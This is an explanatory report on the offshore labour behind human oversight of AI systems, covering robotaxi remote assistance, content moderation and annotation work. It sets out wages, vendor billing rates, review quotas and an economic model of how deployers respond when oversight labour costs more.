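# Cheap Offshore Labour and the Human Oversight of AI

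## What offshore oversight work is and where it sits in AI systems

Human oversight of AI is work in which a person checks, advises, corrects or stops an AI system, or judges its outputs so that someone can correct it. Much of this work happens far from the people who use the system. When a driverless taxi in Phoenix meets a confusing row of traffic cones, a worker in the Philippines may tell it which lane the cones close. Office workers in Kenya have decided which Facebook posts stay online, and freelancers in India compare chatbot answers. The companies that build or run these systems mostly use a vendor, an outsourcing company that employs or contracts the workers and bills the client. The same work costs far less in the worker's country than in the client's, and this gap is called the wage differential. Human oversight may be affordable only because of that gap, but testing this requires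 first looking at what the workers do.

### Three kinds of work

In remote assistance, a person advises a machine from a distance while the machine controls its own movement. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a typical case in *Fleet response* (2024). A car reaches roadworks with cones in an odd pattern and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage. Usually the agent only answers the question, but in harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The agent has no brake or steering wheel, and the software can reject the advice. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that agents do not monitor cars between requests. An exchange typically lasts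 seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for another car's question.

Sources disagree about how much influence this leaves the agent. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an agent's wrong information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the case to challenge the industry's assurance that its cars ignore bad advice. The safety researcher Philip Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that supplying a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. Remote driving in the plain sense, where a person moves the vehicle, is a different job. Tesla told the senator that its operators can do this at up to 10 miles per hour.

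Content moderation means deciding whether posts, images or videos break a platform's rules. At Meta, which owns Facebook, software checks content first and removes a large amount of it automatically, according to the company's *How review teams work*. People review what the software missed or could not settle. For example, a reviewer might see a post containing a word that some people use as a slur and others have reclaimed. Meta sometimes supplies a note on the word's history. The reviewer leaves the post up, takes it down, or passes it to a specialist, but does not write the rule being applied. This work is oversight of AI because the reviewer settles cases that an automated classifier left open or corrects ones it got wrong.

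Annotation is labelling data or rating model outputs for use in training or testing an AI system. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes comparing two models' answers to the same prompt and deciding which was better. The effect of a single rating is hard to determine, because it joins a large pool that a developer later uses to adjust or score a model. The worker often does not know who the developer is. Outlier, the vendor in this case, hides its clients behind code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics.

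### Oversight during operation and oversight through training

Remote assistants and moderators work while the system is running, and their decisions affect the ride or post they are handling. Annotators' work mostly affects users through the next version of a model. Sociologists who study this labour make a similar distinction. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that first appeared in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. "Preparation" is generating and labelling the data from which a model learns. "Verification" is checking outputs after release, for instance whether search results match what the user typed. "Impersonation" is a person acting partly or wholly in place of the algorithm. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) extends "impersonation" to people who help an algorithm through situations it cannot handle, which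 would include remote assistance. Waymo would presumably object to the term, since its software keeps driving throughout.

Only some annotation counts as oversight. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in video footage, or records their own voice for a speech system, is supplying raw material before there is any output to check. Comparing two chatbot answers does count, because the worker judges something a model has done and the developer can act on the judgement. A single vendor can do both kinds of work. Scale AI, Outlier's parent company, ran some client data through its own models first and had people fix the errors in the resulting labels, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). Those people were checking an AI system, but it was a labelling tool and not the product that the labels would train.

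Moderation can be both oversight and training work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms use moderators' decisions to train automated detection. A single decision can therefore correct the current classifier and help build a successor that needs less human review.

The distinction matters for cost. Spending on oversight during operation grows with use, unless the review rate (human reviews or interventions per ride or per thousand posts, for example) falls fast enough to offset the growth. Spending on annotation depends more on how often developers train and test new models. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that this spending will not dwindle as models mature. Their economic model treats evaluation, auditing and exception handling as a lasting input to AI, like any other factor of production,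 rather than a temporary step towards full automation. This claim is theoretical and needs evidence about what developers continue to buy.

### From client to vendor to worker

The basic chain runs from a technology company to an outsourcing firm to the workers. In January 2022 Meta said its partner companies had over 15,000 reviewers, and Waymo oversees its agents in the Philippines through "vendor partners" alongside its own supervisors. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms behind moderation and annotation work in Africa, with activity in 43 of the continent's 55 countries and mostly North American and European clients. The work is easy to miss from outside because a contract may describe someone as a customer service representative when the job combines moderation, annotation and support calls.

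Vendors range from online marketplaces, where software assigns tasks to nominally independent contractors, to ordinary offices with managers and employment contracts. There can be many intermediaries between the client and the worker. Tubaro and colleagues met a French worker who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The job came from an American client through a Chinese platform, which had posted it on a Japanese website, recruited through a Spanish subcontractor and left daily management to a contractor in Italy.

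The same researchers found preparation work at every kind of vendor. It suits marketplaces, where volume matters more than trust. Verification and impersonation tend to go to firms with stable teams, because clients want accuracy and discretion. In Madagascar, the researchers saw verification only in formal companies. So clients who buy oversight compare something closer to the loaded hourly cost (the worker's pay plus the vendor's margin, management, equipment and benefits) than to the wage alone.

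Three properties let these tasks travel. They are digital, they break into short units, and a client can measure the results. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 for those abroad. McNamara's letter describes remote driving as far more sensitive to such delays than advice is, since the car goes on driving while it waits for an answer. In other words, the choice to give agents advice and not control also makes it practical to seat them across an ocean. (Markey's office is less relaxed, and notes that no research or federal standard has established what delay is safe for remote assistance.)

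A moderation queue is already a series of short, separate decisions, and Rani and Dhir describe in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* how platforms and outsourcing firms cut larger annotation jobs into microtasks and pay a small sum for each. Companies measure this work in several ways. Meta audits a sample of reviewers' decisions, as it explains in *Helping reviewers make the right calls*. Scale had a second layer of workers review the first layer's work, and tied pay to speed and accuracy. These checks mostly measure whether a worker agrees with a rulebook or a colleague, which is not quite the same as whether the worker is right. They also do little to improve communication between the people who write a rule and the people who apply it. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that separating the two groups creates "the gap between policy and protocol."

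Some of this work stays onshore. Waymo reserves collisions and dealings with the police for a team based entirely in the United States. For work that does go abroad, language, local knowledge and old colonial ties narrow the choice of country before companies compare wages. Meta hires Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, for Mexican posts. French technology companies often look to Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French.

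### A short history

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses paid people, often a few cents a job, to do small tasks that software did badly. The best-known result is probably ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that more than 50,000 people labelled and that researchers used in 2012 to show the power of deep learning. Tubaro and colleagues cite research that puts three quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers in the United States, so most of this work was not offshore, and the early savings came less from geography than from piece rates and the lack of an employment contract. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave such labour its usual name, "ghost work", in a 2019 book. Their Harvard Business Review essay, *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, argues that services which companies advertise as AI often route requests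 to people.

The shift abroad came with self-driving cars. Around 2017 carmakers began asking for labels that were at least 99% accurate, MIT Technology Review reports, and Mechanical Turk lost ground to specialised vendors. Scale recruited first in the Philippines and Kenya. After Venezuela's economy collapsed, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had signed up with two of Scale's competitors by mid-2018, and Scale began recruiting there in 2019. Chatbots have since changed where companies recruit. Outlier, which dates from 2023, recruits in Britain, Germany and Portugal as well as in India, partly because rating a model's prose can take specialist knowledge. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 without giving a specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports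 that two months earlier Amazon had stopped taking new customers for Augmented AI, a service that sent uncertain model predictions to human reviewers.

### When a review is more than nominal

A company can pay someone to review an AI system's outputs without preventing any harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and concludes that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough to see what to do and when), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who sees every problem but has a broken stop button cannot intervene, and someone who watches a fleet of cars that almost never need help will eventually stop paying attention, even if the button works.

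For outsourced work a slightly different list is more practical, because an outsider can compare it with contracts, screens and shift records. A review is more than nominal if the person has

- the information to tell a good output from a bad one, including enough context about the case
- the competence to use that information, which covers training, language and local knowledge
- the time to reach a judgement
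- the power to change the outcome.

The requirements for information and power come from Sterz and colleagues. They leave competence out of their definition because it only makes a person more likely to meet the other requirements, and they treat time pressure as something that erodes knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. Competence and time are listed separately here because a client can cut training hours and seconds per item without anyone outside noticing. This change leaves out motives, which also matter. An annotator who loses the fee when a timer runs out has a reason to finish and less reason to look carefully. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, so pay and conditions could affect a review even when all four requirements are met.

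Like the original requirements, these conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Annotators seem to be in the weakest position on this test. They often don't know who the client is, they work against the clock, and they have almost no power over any particular output. Their pooled ratings can change a model a great deal, but the developer decides how to use them. Moderators have direct power over a post, but they may lack time and context. For remote assistance, the result depends almost entirely on the fourth condition and on what the software does with a wrong answer.

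### The question

One way to test whether oversight depends on cheap labour is to imagine that the loaded hourly cost of an agent in the Philippines rose to that of one in Arizona. The deployer could pay more, move the work, check less, automate the checking or withdraw the product. The checking depended on the wage differential if it then became a formality or stopped, but not if it continued at much the same depth. Automation is harder to classify, because a check can continue without the person who made it, and whether anything is lost then depends on how well a model reviewer (an AI model doing the person's job) performs.

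AI services differ in how much they depend on cheap offshore labour. Of the seven autonomous-vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas. The other six already pay American prices for this labour, and Aurora's reply describes its assistants as employees who are eligible for bonuses and shares. By contrast, Tubaro and colleagues traced the work behind "smart" cameras in French shops to the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital. The cameras were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically, but workers there were watching the feeds and spotting the shoplifters themselves. That product probably would not survive at French wages. Most offshore oversight falls between these two cases, and its place depends on how often the system needs human review as much as on the hourly cost. A better-paid agent who answers one question every hundred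 rides may barely affect the fare, while one who must watch every minute of footage could cost more than the service earns.

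## What overseers are paid and what clients are charged

For each hour of oversight, the worker receives a wage and the vendor bills the client at a separate rate. Nearly all the public evidence concerns the wage, although the billed rate matters more for whether a deployer can afford the work. Journalists and researchers have pieced together wages from payslips, contracts, lawsuits and surveys, mostly for moderators and for annotators without specialist knowledge. Experts who rate model outputs can earn far more.

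### Hourly pay offshore and onshore

The most reliable figure for offshore pay comes from the Philippines. Fairwork (2025), a research project run from Oxford and Berlin, assessed the vendor Appen's office in Cavite, near Manila, where about 1,400 people label data and moderate content. Managers provided documents, 129 workers answered a survey between November 2024 and February 2025, and 14 gave interviews. Staff receive a fixed 16,222.73 pesos ($278) a month before tax, including small allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. That comes to $12.73 a day, or about $1.59 an hour over an eight-hour day.

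Freelancers on online platforms can earn even less. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed roughly 700 Egyptian platform workers and found that they earned an average of $1.22 an hour. Only part of this work is oversight, since the tasks ranged from annotating text to liking posts. One respondent complained that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. That is a single worker's claim, but *Engineered precarities* (2026), written for the German development agency GIZ, also notes that a worker's location can affect the pay a company offers. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, reports that Spanish audio recorded in Spain can earn over three times as much as Spanish audio recorded in Latin America, though this may be because clients want the Iberian accent.

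The best recent source on American pay is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Part-time employees earned $14.60, independent contractors $20.50 and full-time employees $21. In Britain, AlgorithmWatch spoke to a prospective doctoral student who began rating chatbots for Outlier at $15 an hour. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in December 2024, a former contractor alleges that Outlier's parent, Scale AI, promised $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

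Pay figures for moderators are patchier. The Guardian saw contracts in Ghana with base pay starting at about 1,300 cedis (£64) a month, according to its 2025 investigation, which Graphic Online republished as *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*. Base pay is only part of what those workers earn, and the size of that part is disputed. In Colombia, TikTok moderators interviewed around 2023 described pay of $10 a day, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025).

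The table converts monthly and daily pay to hours by assuming a 40-hour week and an eight-hour day.

| Place and date | Work | Reported pay | Per hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offshore** | | | | |
| Philippines, 2024–25 | Annotation and moderation, office employees | $278 a month with allowances | $1.59 | Fairwork: company documents, survey, interviews |
| Egypt, 2025 | Mixed platform tasks, freelancers | $1.22 an hour, average | $1.22 | Raymond and colleagues: survey |
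| Ghana, 2025 | Moderation, office employees | £64 a month, base pay only | £0.37 | Graphic Online: contracts the Guardian saw |
| Colombia, about 2022 | Moderation, office employees | $10 a day | $1.25 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism: interviews |
| **Onshore** | | | | |
| United States, 2025 | Rating and other data work, part-time employees | $14.60 an hour, median | $14.60 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity: survey |
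| United States, 2025 | The same, full-time employees | $21 an hour, median | $21 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity: survey |
| United States, 2025 | The same, independent contractors | $20.50 an hour, median | $20.50 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity: survey |
| Britain, 2024–25 | Chatbot rating, freelancer | $15 an hour to start | $15 | AlgorithmWatch: one interview |

At exchange rates, an American part-timer earns about nine times as much per hour as an Appen employee in Cavite, and an American contractor earns about seventeen times as much as an Egyptian freelancer. Some of the gap reflects skill, since the American sample includes technical writers and people with doctorates. For plain search rating the ratio is closer to eight, based on a worker at Telus, another vendor, who put the company's American rate at $12 to $14. The data for both American groups don't list moderators' pay separately, so the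 moderation rows have no direct American comparison.

### Pay against local living costs

Most of the wage gap seems to come from the general level of wages in each country, rather than from vendors paying overseers unusually little by local standards. With allowances, the Appen employee earns 743 pesos a day, a third more than the regional minimum wage of 560. The Telus rater, who lives in Missouri, earned $14 an hour where the minimum was $13.75.

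That does not mean the pay is enough to live on. The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, puts the living wage in Appen's region at 1,146 pesos a day, so the Appen wage covers about 65% of it. Appen's managers argued that the benchmark should apply to a family's combined income, but IBON told Fairwork to apply it to each earner because nobody can say how many earners a household has. Among the Appen respondents, 57% worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. Among the American workers, 63% often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

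Egyptian respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from the platforms, against a minimum wage of about $147, but they spent only 12.3 hours a week on them and nearly half had another job. Their hourly earnings slightly exceeded the $1.01 that Raymond and colleagues give as Egypt's average. A 40-hour week at $1.22 would bring in about $211 a month, but the platforms don't offer 40 steady hours. Nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made under $30, and many had incomes that varied sharply over three months.

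Raising Appen's pay to IBON's living wage would take a 54% increase, but the wage would still be only about $2.45 an hour, roughly a sixth of the American median. A campaign for decent local pay would therefore raise the cost of oversight far less than a rule requiring American staff, so we can infer little about the effects of one from evidence about the other.

### Unpaid hours

Platforms usually pay only for finished tasks, so the time a worker spends looking for tasks, studying instructions or sitting qualification tests costs the client nothing. In an earlier Fairwork survey of 752 workers in 94 countries, this unpaid time made up 26.8% of working time and earnings averaged $2.15 an hour, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South in which the share was 34%, or 7.8 hours of a 22.7-hour week.

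Onshore workers also put in unpaid time. The British student spent 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid ones on Outlier, which cut the effective rate from $15 an hour to $11.25. Other Outlier workers estimated that unpaid time reduced their pay to about $7 an hour in Germany, under $5 in the United States and about $4 in Portugal. In the American survey, 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available, and 53% were paid nothing for qualifying tests. On these estimates, some American platform workers earn perhaps three times as much as a Filipino office employee, a much smaller gap than the posted rates suggest.

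A law requiring platforms to pay for unpaid working time could also raise clients' costs, even if the advertised wage stayed the same. If platforms had to pay at the same rate for the 26.8% of time that is unpaid, labour would cost 37% more for each productive hour. If 34% were unpaid, the increase would be 52%.

For its *Cloudwork Ratings*, Fairwork (2025) surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries and examined 16 platforms. It found enough evidence that most workers earned their local minimum wage at only four of them. Clickworker, Remotasks, Mechanical Turk and Appen's online platform, which all handle annotation, were not among the four. Fairwork withholds a point when it finds too little evidence, so the ratings don't show that these platforms pay less than the minimum.

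The International Labour Organization's 2018 survey of 3,500 platform workers in 75 countries found average earnings of $4.43 an hour. Raymond and colleagues compare that with their figure of $1.22 for Egypt and conclude that hourly rates "remain frozen", although the two numbers would imply a fall of more than 70%. The comparison can't establish a trend in either direction, because one figure is an average across many countries and the other covers only Egypt. Raymond and colleagues also attribute the $4.43 to the whole sample in one place and to developing countries alone in another.

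### The pay dispute in Ghana

Pay is most sharply disputed in Accra, where about 150 people moderate Facebook and Instagram for Meta, which moved the work there from Kenya. They work for Majorel, a subsidiary of the French vendor Teleperformance. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that their contracts offer base pay of about 1,300 cedis a month plus performance bonuses. The upper range of these bonuses is about 4,900 cedis (£243), well below the estimated cost of living in Accra. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit preparing lawsuits over the site, said that moderators lost pay for missing targets and that overtime reportedly paid less than normal hours.

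Teleperformance gave a very different account, saying that monthly pay was roughly 10 times Ghana's minimum wage for local moderators and 16 times for those who had relocated from other countries. Those totals include project and transport allowances, a language premium "and more", all of which the company says it pays automatically, regardless of performance. Meta said its contracts require vendors to pay reviewers above the industry standard in each market.

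Both accounts can be accurate because they count different parts of moderators' pay. In a separate statement to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Teleperformance said that base pay alone was more than double the minimum wage. If that base is the 1,300 cedis in the contracts, the minimum wage must be below 650 cedis a month. Ten times the minimum is then at most 6,500 cedis (about £320), and sixteen times is at most 10,400 (about £515). On these figures, as much as four fifths of a local moderator's pay, and an even larger share for someone who relocated, would come on top of the base. Counting only base pay and bonuses therefore leaves out most of the money Teleperformance includes. Comparing pay with the minimum wage widens the difference further, because the minimum is so low that a moderator can earn double and still be unable to live on it.

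It is still unclear whether workers can depend on the extra money. Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* describes much of the pay as "so-called 'bonuses'" that require hitting targets, under rules the moderators find opaque. Wilmot and Hall (2025), in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence*, also report moderators saying that opaque targets determine whether they can scrape by. Teleperformance's statement is hard to reconcile with these accounts, unless the two sides are using "bonus" for different payments. Payslips from a moderator who missed the targets would largely settle the question.

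The dispute matters less for the client's costs than for the workers. Even £515 a month is just under £3 an hour, about a quarter of the British minimum wage of £12.21. Teleperformance also offers housing, which would raise the cost of each moderator somewhat.

### From the wage to the client's bill

The best public example of a billed rate is several years old. It comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four employees. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, a San Francisco vendor with staff in Nairobi. Around three dozen workers labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT.

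OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior staff who checked their work up to $2. Junior pay consisted of a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed the range, saying workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts.

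The client paid between three and nine times what the worker took home, depending on whose figures one uses. Sama said the $12.50 also covered buildings and equipment, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit. The company's margin is unknown because it did not publish a breakdown.

If the vendor's other costs stayed the same, doubling take-home pay of $1.32 an hour would raise the client's hourly rate from $12.50 to $13.82, an increase of 11%. Doubling a $2 wage would raise the rate to $14.50, up 16%, and doubling Sama's top figure of $3.74 would raise it to $16.24, up 30%. The whole $200,000 contract would buy 16,000 hours at $12.50, so doubling a $1.32 wage would have added about $21,000. By January 2023, about ten months after the work ended, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

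This calculation understates the increase in the client's bill. It uses take-home pay, which leaves out tax, and it treats the wages of analysts and team leaders as fixed, though they would probably expect a rise as well. The bill would rise further if the vendor set its margin as a percentage of labour costs. In the extreme case where every item grew in proportion to wages, the bill would double.

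Even so, the example suggests that an office vendor's price responds less to wages than the pay gap implies. Replacing the $1.32 wage with the American median of $15, and changing nothing else, gives a rate of $26.18, which is slightly more than double the original rate for a wage about eleven times as high. Moving the work to America would cost more than that, since supervisors and offices are also more expensive there. Online marketplaces don't have to pay for offices or team leaders in the same way, so wages may make up more of the client's price, and a wage rise could increase that price more sharply.

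### Quotas and seconds per decision

The cost of a review depends on the hourly cost of labour and on how long the review takes, which the client can also change. GIZ describes how vendors control this time with software that gives workers one task at a time and measures their speed and accuracy. Poor scores can lead to a warning or removal from the job, and some workers also have to meet team targets. At Appen's Philippine office, one in five survey respondents struggled to meet targets and faced reprimands for missing them.

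Foxglove reports that moderators in Ghana sometimes have just 20 seconds for a video. That may be enough to recognise a beheading or approve a clip of someone's dog. It is too short to watch a one-minute video at normal speed, let alone work out whether a speaker is making a threat or quoting one. In those cases the review fails the time condition set out earlier, even if the moderator has the right language, training and authority to remove the post.

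How often this happens depends on whether the 20-second target is an average or a limit on each video. If it is an average, a moderator whose queue is full of easy clips can save time on those and spend it on the hard ones. Foxglove's word "sometimes" doesn't make clear which it is, and the group is gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Experience elsewhere varies. A Colombian TikTok moderator in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) had a target of 900 videos, which would allow 32 seconds each over an eight-hour shift without breaks. The Bureau's reporters have since spoken to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, and *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025) records that many found their targets attainable while others called them unsustainable. Even an attainable target gives moderators a reason to hurry, since performance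 bonuses can make up a quarter of their pay.

Annotators work under similar limits. At Sama, three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows roughly two to four minutes per passage. The company said the number was 70, which allows nearly eight. Passages could run to well over 1,000 words, and reading 1,000 words in just over two minutes requires a pace of about 460 words a minute, with no time left to decide on a label. Higher-paid workers evidently did not get more time. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times for tasks, and more than half of these said the times were often too short for accurate work. A Telus rater described having five minutes of paid time to check a video that might last three hours.

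The Sama rate helps explain why. At $12.50 an hour, a 20-second decision costs the client about 7 cents. Meta's rate in Ghana is not public, so this is only an illustration. Giving the moderator 40 seconds doubles the cost to 14 cents, because the client must buy twice as many hours, and the price of each hour includes management and office space. Doubling a $1.32 hourly wage adds less than a cent per decision. A client could offset that raise by cutting the target from 20 seconds to 18, which an outsider would struggle to detect. On this arithmetic, doubling an overseer's time costs much more than doubling their wage, and cheap labour doesn't guarantee that clients will buy enough of it.

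### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these figures come from people who chose to talk. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which could attract those with grievances. Fairwork states that neither of its surveys aimed for a representative sample. Mushro, who works with the annotation company Sapien AI, found that half of 30 Latin American annotators were paid only sometimes or infrequently, but recruited them partly through informal chat groups and acknowledges self-selection. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), which covers Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, draws on interviews with 113 workers, a large number for this kind of research but a tiny part of the workforce. The findings are consistent enough across countries and methods that it is hard to doubt offshore pay is low in dollar terms, but the exact averages are much less reliable.

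The limited data on billed rates is a bigger problem for judging affordability. Vendors keep their contracts secret and bind workers with confidentiality agreements, which Meta says protect users' information and the moderators themselves. Because of this secrecy, the pass-through calculation above relies on one client, one vendor and a 2021 price. The percentages could be quite different for a vendor with lower overheads.

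Low pay also does not show that the work would end if wages rose. The Bureau argues that Meta, with $62 billion in annual profit, could afford to pay moderators more and chooses not to. That is plausible, but a company that can afford higher wages may still move the work to a cheaper country. Mark Graham, who directs Fairwork, told the Bureau that it is "very easy to move these jobs from one place to another". The Missouri rater on $14 an hour expected to lose the job when the state minimum rose to $15, but neither the rater nor Graham predicted that the checking itself would stop.

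## What economic theory predicts if oversight labour costs more

Economic theory can help predict when a wage rise would end human checking of AI and when it would only move the work elsewhere. Economists developed most of this theory with factories in mind, but it still helps identify the facts that would determine a deployer's response.

### The cost per output

The cost of human oversight per unit of output is

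c = r × t × w / u

where r is the review rate, t is the hours each review takes, w is the loaded hourly cost, and u is the share of paid time that workers spend reviewing. The formula needs u because clients also pay for breaks, training and waiting. On piece-rate platforms the workers absorb most of that time themselves, so for the client u is close to 1.

Suppose a system needs 2 reviews per 1,000 outputs, each review takes 30 seconds, and u is 0.8. Oversight then costs about $0.08 per 1,000 outputs at $4 an hour, and about $0.52 at $25 an hour. For a product that earns $1 per 1,000 outputs, such as a free service funded by advertising, oversight rises from 8% to 52% of revenue. If the product's other costs are $0.60 per 1,000 outputs, a profit of $0.32 becomes a loss of $0.12. For a product that earns $100 per 1,000 outputs, the same wage rise takes oversight from 0.08% to 0.52% of revenue,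 which might be too small a change for the owner to notice.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting wage, and $4 an hour is low for an office vendor. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour in 2021. At that rate the same checks cost 26 cents, and raising the rate to $25 would only double the cost.

Because the terms multiply, a cut in one can cancel a rise in another. To keep the bill at 8 cents while paying $25 an hour, a deployer could review one output in about 3,100 instead of one in 500, or give each review 4.8 seconds. It could also cut idle time. Some remote assistants must always be waiting so that one is free when a car needs help. If u drops from 0.8 to 0.2, an agent on $4 an hour costs as much per answer as a $16 agent with u still at 0.8. Cheap labour therefore pays for short queues as well as reviews, and a deployer could save money by letting the queues grow without changing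 the review rate.

### Five responses to a higher wage

The table sets out what a deployer can do when w rises, and when each response is likely.

| Response | Change in the formula | Likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more | w rises and the rest stays put | Oversight is a small part of revenue and hard to replace, or a law fixes the amount of checking |
| Move the work | w rises by less | The task travels easily and another country has workers with the right language |
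| Thin out the checking | r or t falls | Outsiders can't see the cut and its harm falls on someone else |
| Automate | Human r falls and the computing bill rises | A model reviewer is accurate enough for the deployer's purposes |
| Withdraw the product | Output falls, in one market or everywhere | Oversight is a large part of revenue and customers won't pay more |

Much of this follows from the Hicks-Marshall rules of derived demand, which take their name from the British economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. (The demand is "derived" because employers want workers for the sake of what they help to sell.) As the textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* explains, a wage rise cuts employment in two ways: employers replace workers with other inputs, and they sell less because their prices go up. Employment falls furthest when

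- customers readily abandon the product if its price rises
- the employer can easily use something else in place of the workers
- that something else stays cheap as employers buy more of it
- the workers account for a large share of costs.

The first condition is stronger for one company than for a whole industry, since customers can switch to a rival more easily than they can give up the product. Similarly, if pay rises only in Kenya, clients can hire Ghanaian moderators instead, and Kenyan jobs may disappear while the amount of checking barely changes. Moving the work saves nothing if pay rises everywhere, so clients then have more reason to cut the checking itself. Job losses in one country are therefore poor evidence that oversight has declined.

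Model reviewers meet the third condition unusually well, because one platform's switch from people to software would hardly affect the price of computing. The fourth has an important exception. Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, gives a formula for a competitive industry:

elasticity = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

The elasticity is the percentage fall in employment when the wage rises by 1%. Labour's share of costs is s, σ measures how easily employers can replace labour with other inputs, and η measures how strongly customers react to price. Suppose reviewers are hard to replace (σ = 0.1) and customers react strongly to price (η = 3). The elasticity is then about 0.3 if oversight makes up 8% of costs (s = 0.08) and 1.6 if it makes up 52% (s = 0.52). If instead an AI model can review well (σ = 2) and customers react weakly to price (η = 0.5), the elasticity is 1.9 at the 8% share and 1.2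 at 52%.

Reviewers who cost a company almost nothing can still be at high risk of losing their jobs if something else could do the work. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2011) corrects Hicks's formula and Marshall's rules, so it is safer to use them to predict the direction of an effect than its exact size.

Long-run estimates of the wage elasticity of demand for labour in general are close to 1. *Labor Demand Elasticities* reports 0.93 for British plants in 1984 and between 1.0 and 1.4 for British coal mines, which implies that a 10% wage rise eventually cuts employment by roughly 10%. If that applied to the Sama contract, where doubling a junior labeller's pay would have raised the client's rate by about 11%, OpenAI would have bought about 10% fewer hours. Applying the same elasticity to a rise from $4 to $25 gives a cut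 of 84%. That figure deserves little weight, because the studies cover much smaller changes and a coal mine can't move to another country as labelling work can.

Law can block some of these responses, at least for a while. New York State requires a lifeguard at every public swimming pool, so a city can't react to higher wages by leaving a pool unguarded. According to the same chapter, the city could still build fewer, larger pools in the long run. A rule that set a minimum number of remote assistants per robotaxi might similarly push companies towards bigger vehicles.

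The theory fits least well when deployers reduce the amount of checking. When economists measure how easily employers can replace workers, they hold output constant, so a factory that buys a machine still has to make the same carpet. But a company can still sell a ride with half as much oversight, or run advertisements on a feed with hurried moderation. It has cut the quality of the product without obviously reducing the quantity. Nothing in the four rules limits how far this can go, so the limit has to come from customers, courts or regulators who notice.

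### How a wage gap adds to the amount of oversight

Cheap foreign labour can also create oversight that would not otherwise exist. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, model a firm whose product requires many small tasks. Each takes more labour when someone does it abroad, perhaps because the task is hard to describe in rules or the results are hard to send. The firm moves the easiest tasks first and stops at the task I for which

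w = βt(I) × w*

Here w and w* are home and foreign wages, and βt(I) is the number of foreign hours that replace one home hour. If labour costs $25 an hour at home and $4 abroad, a task moves offshore when fewer than 6.25 foreign hours replace one home hour.

The average saving is smaller than the wage gap suggests, because the last tasks to move abroad save almost nothing. If 60% of tasks move, and the foreign hours they need are spread evenly between 1 and 6.25 for each home hour, the total cost of all tasks falls by about a quarter. If foreign pay rose to $6 an hour, the cut-off would drop from 6.25 foreign hours to about 4.2, and the tasks that distance slows most would return first. In oversight, these would probably be tasks that need local knowledge or long discussion, while simple labelling would stay abroad.

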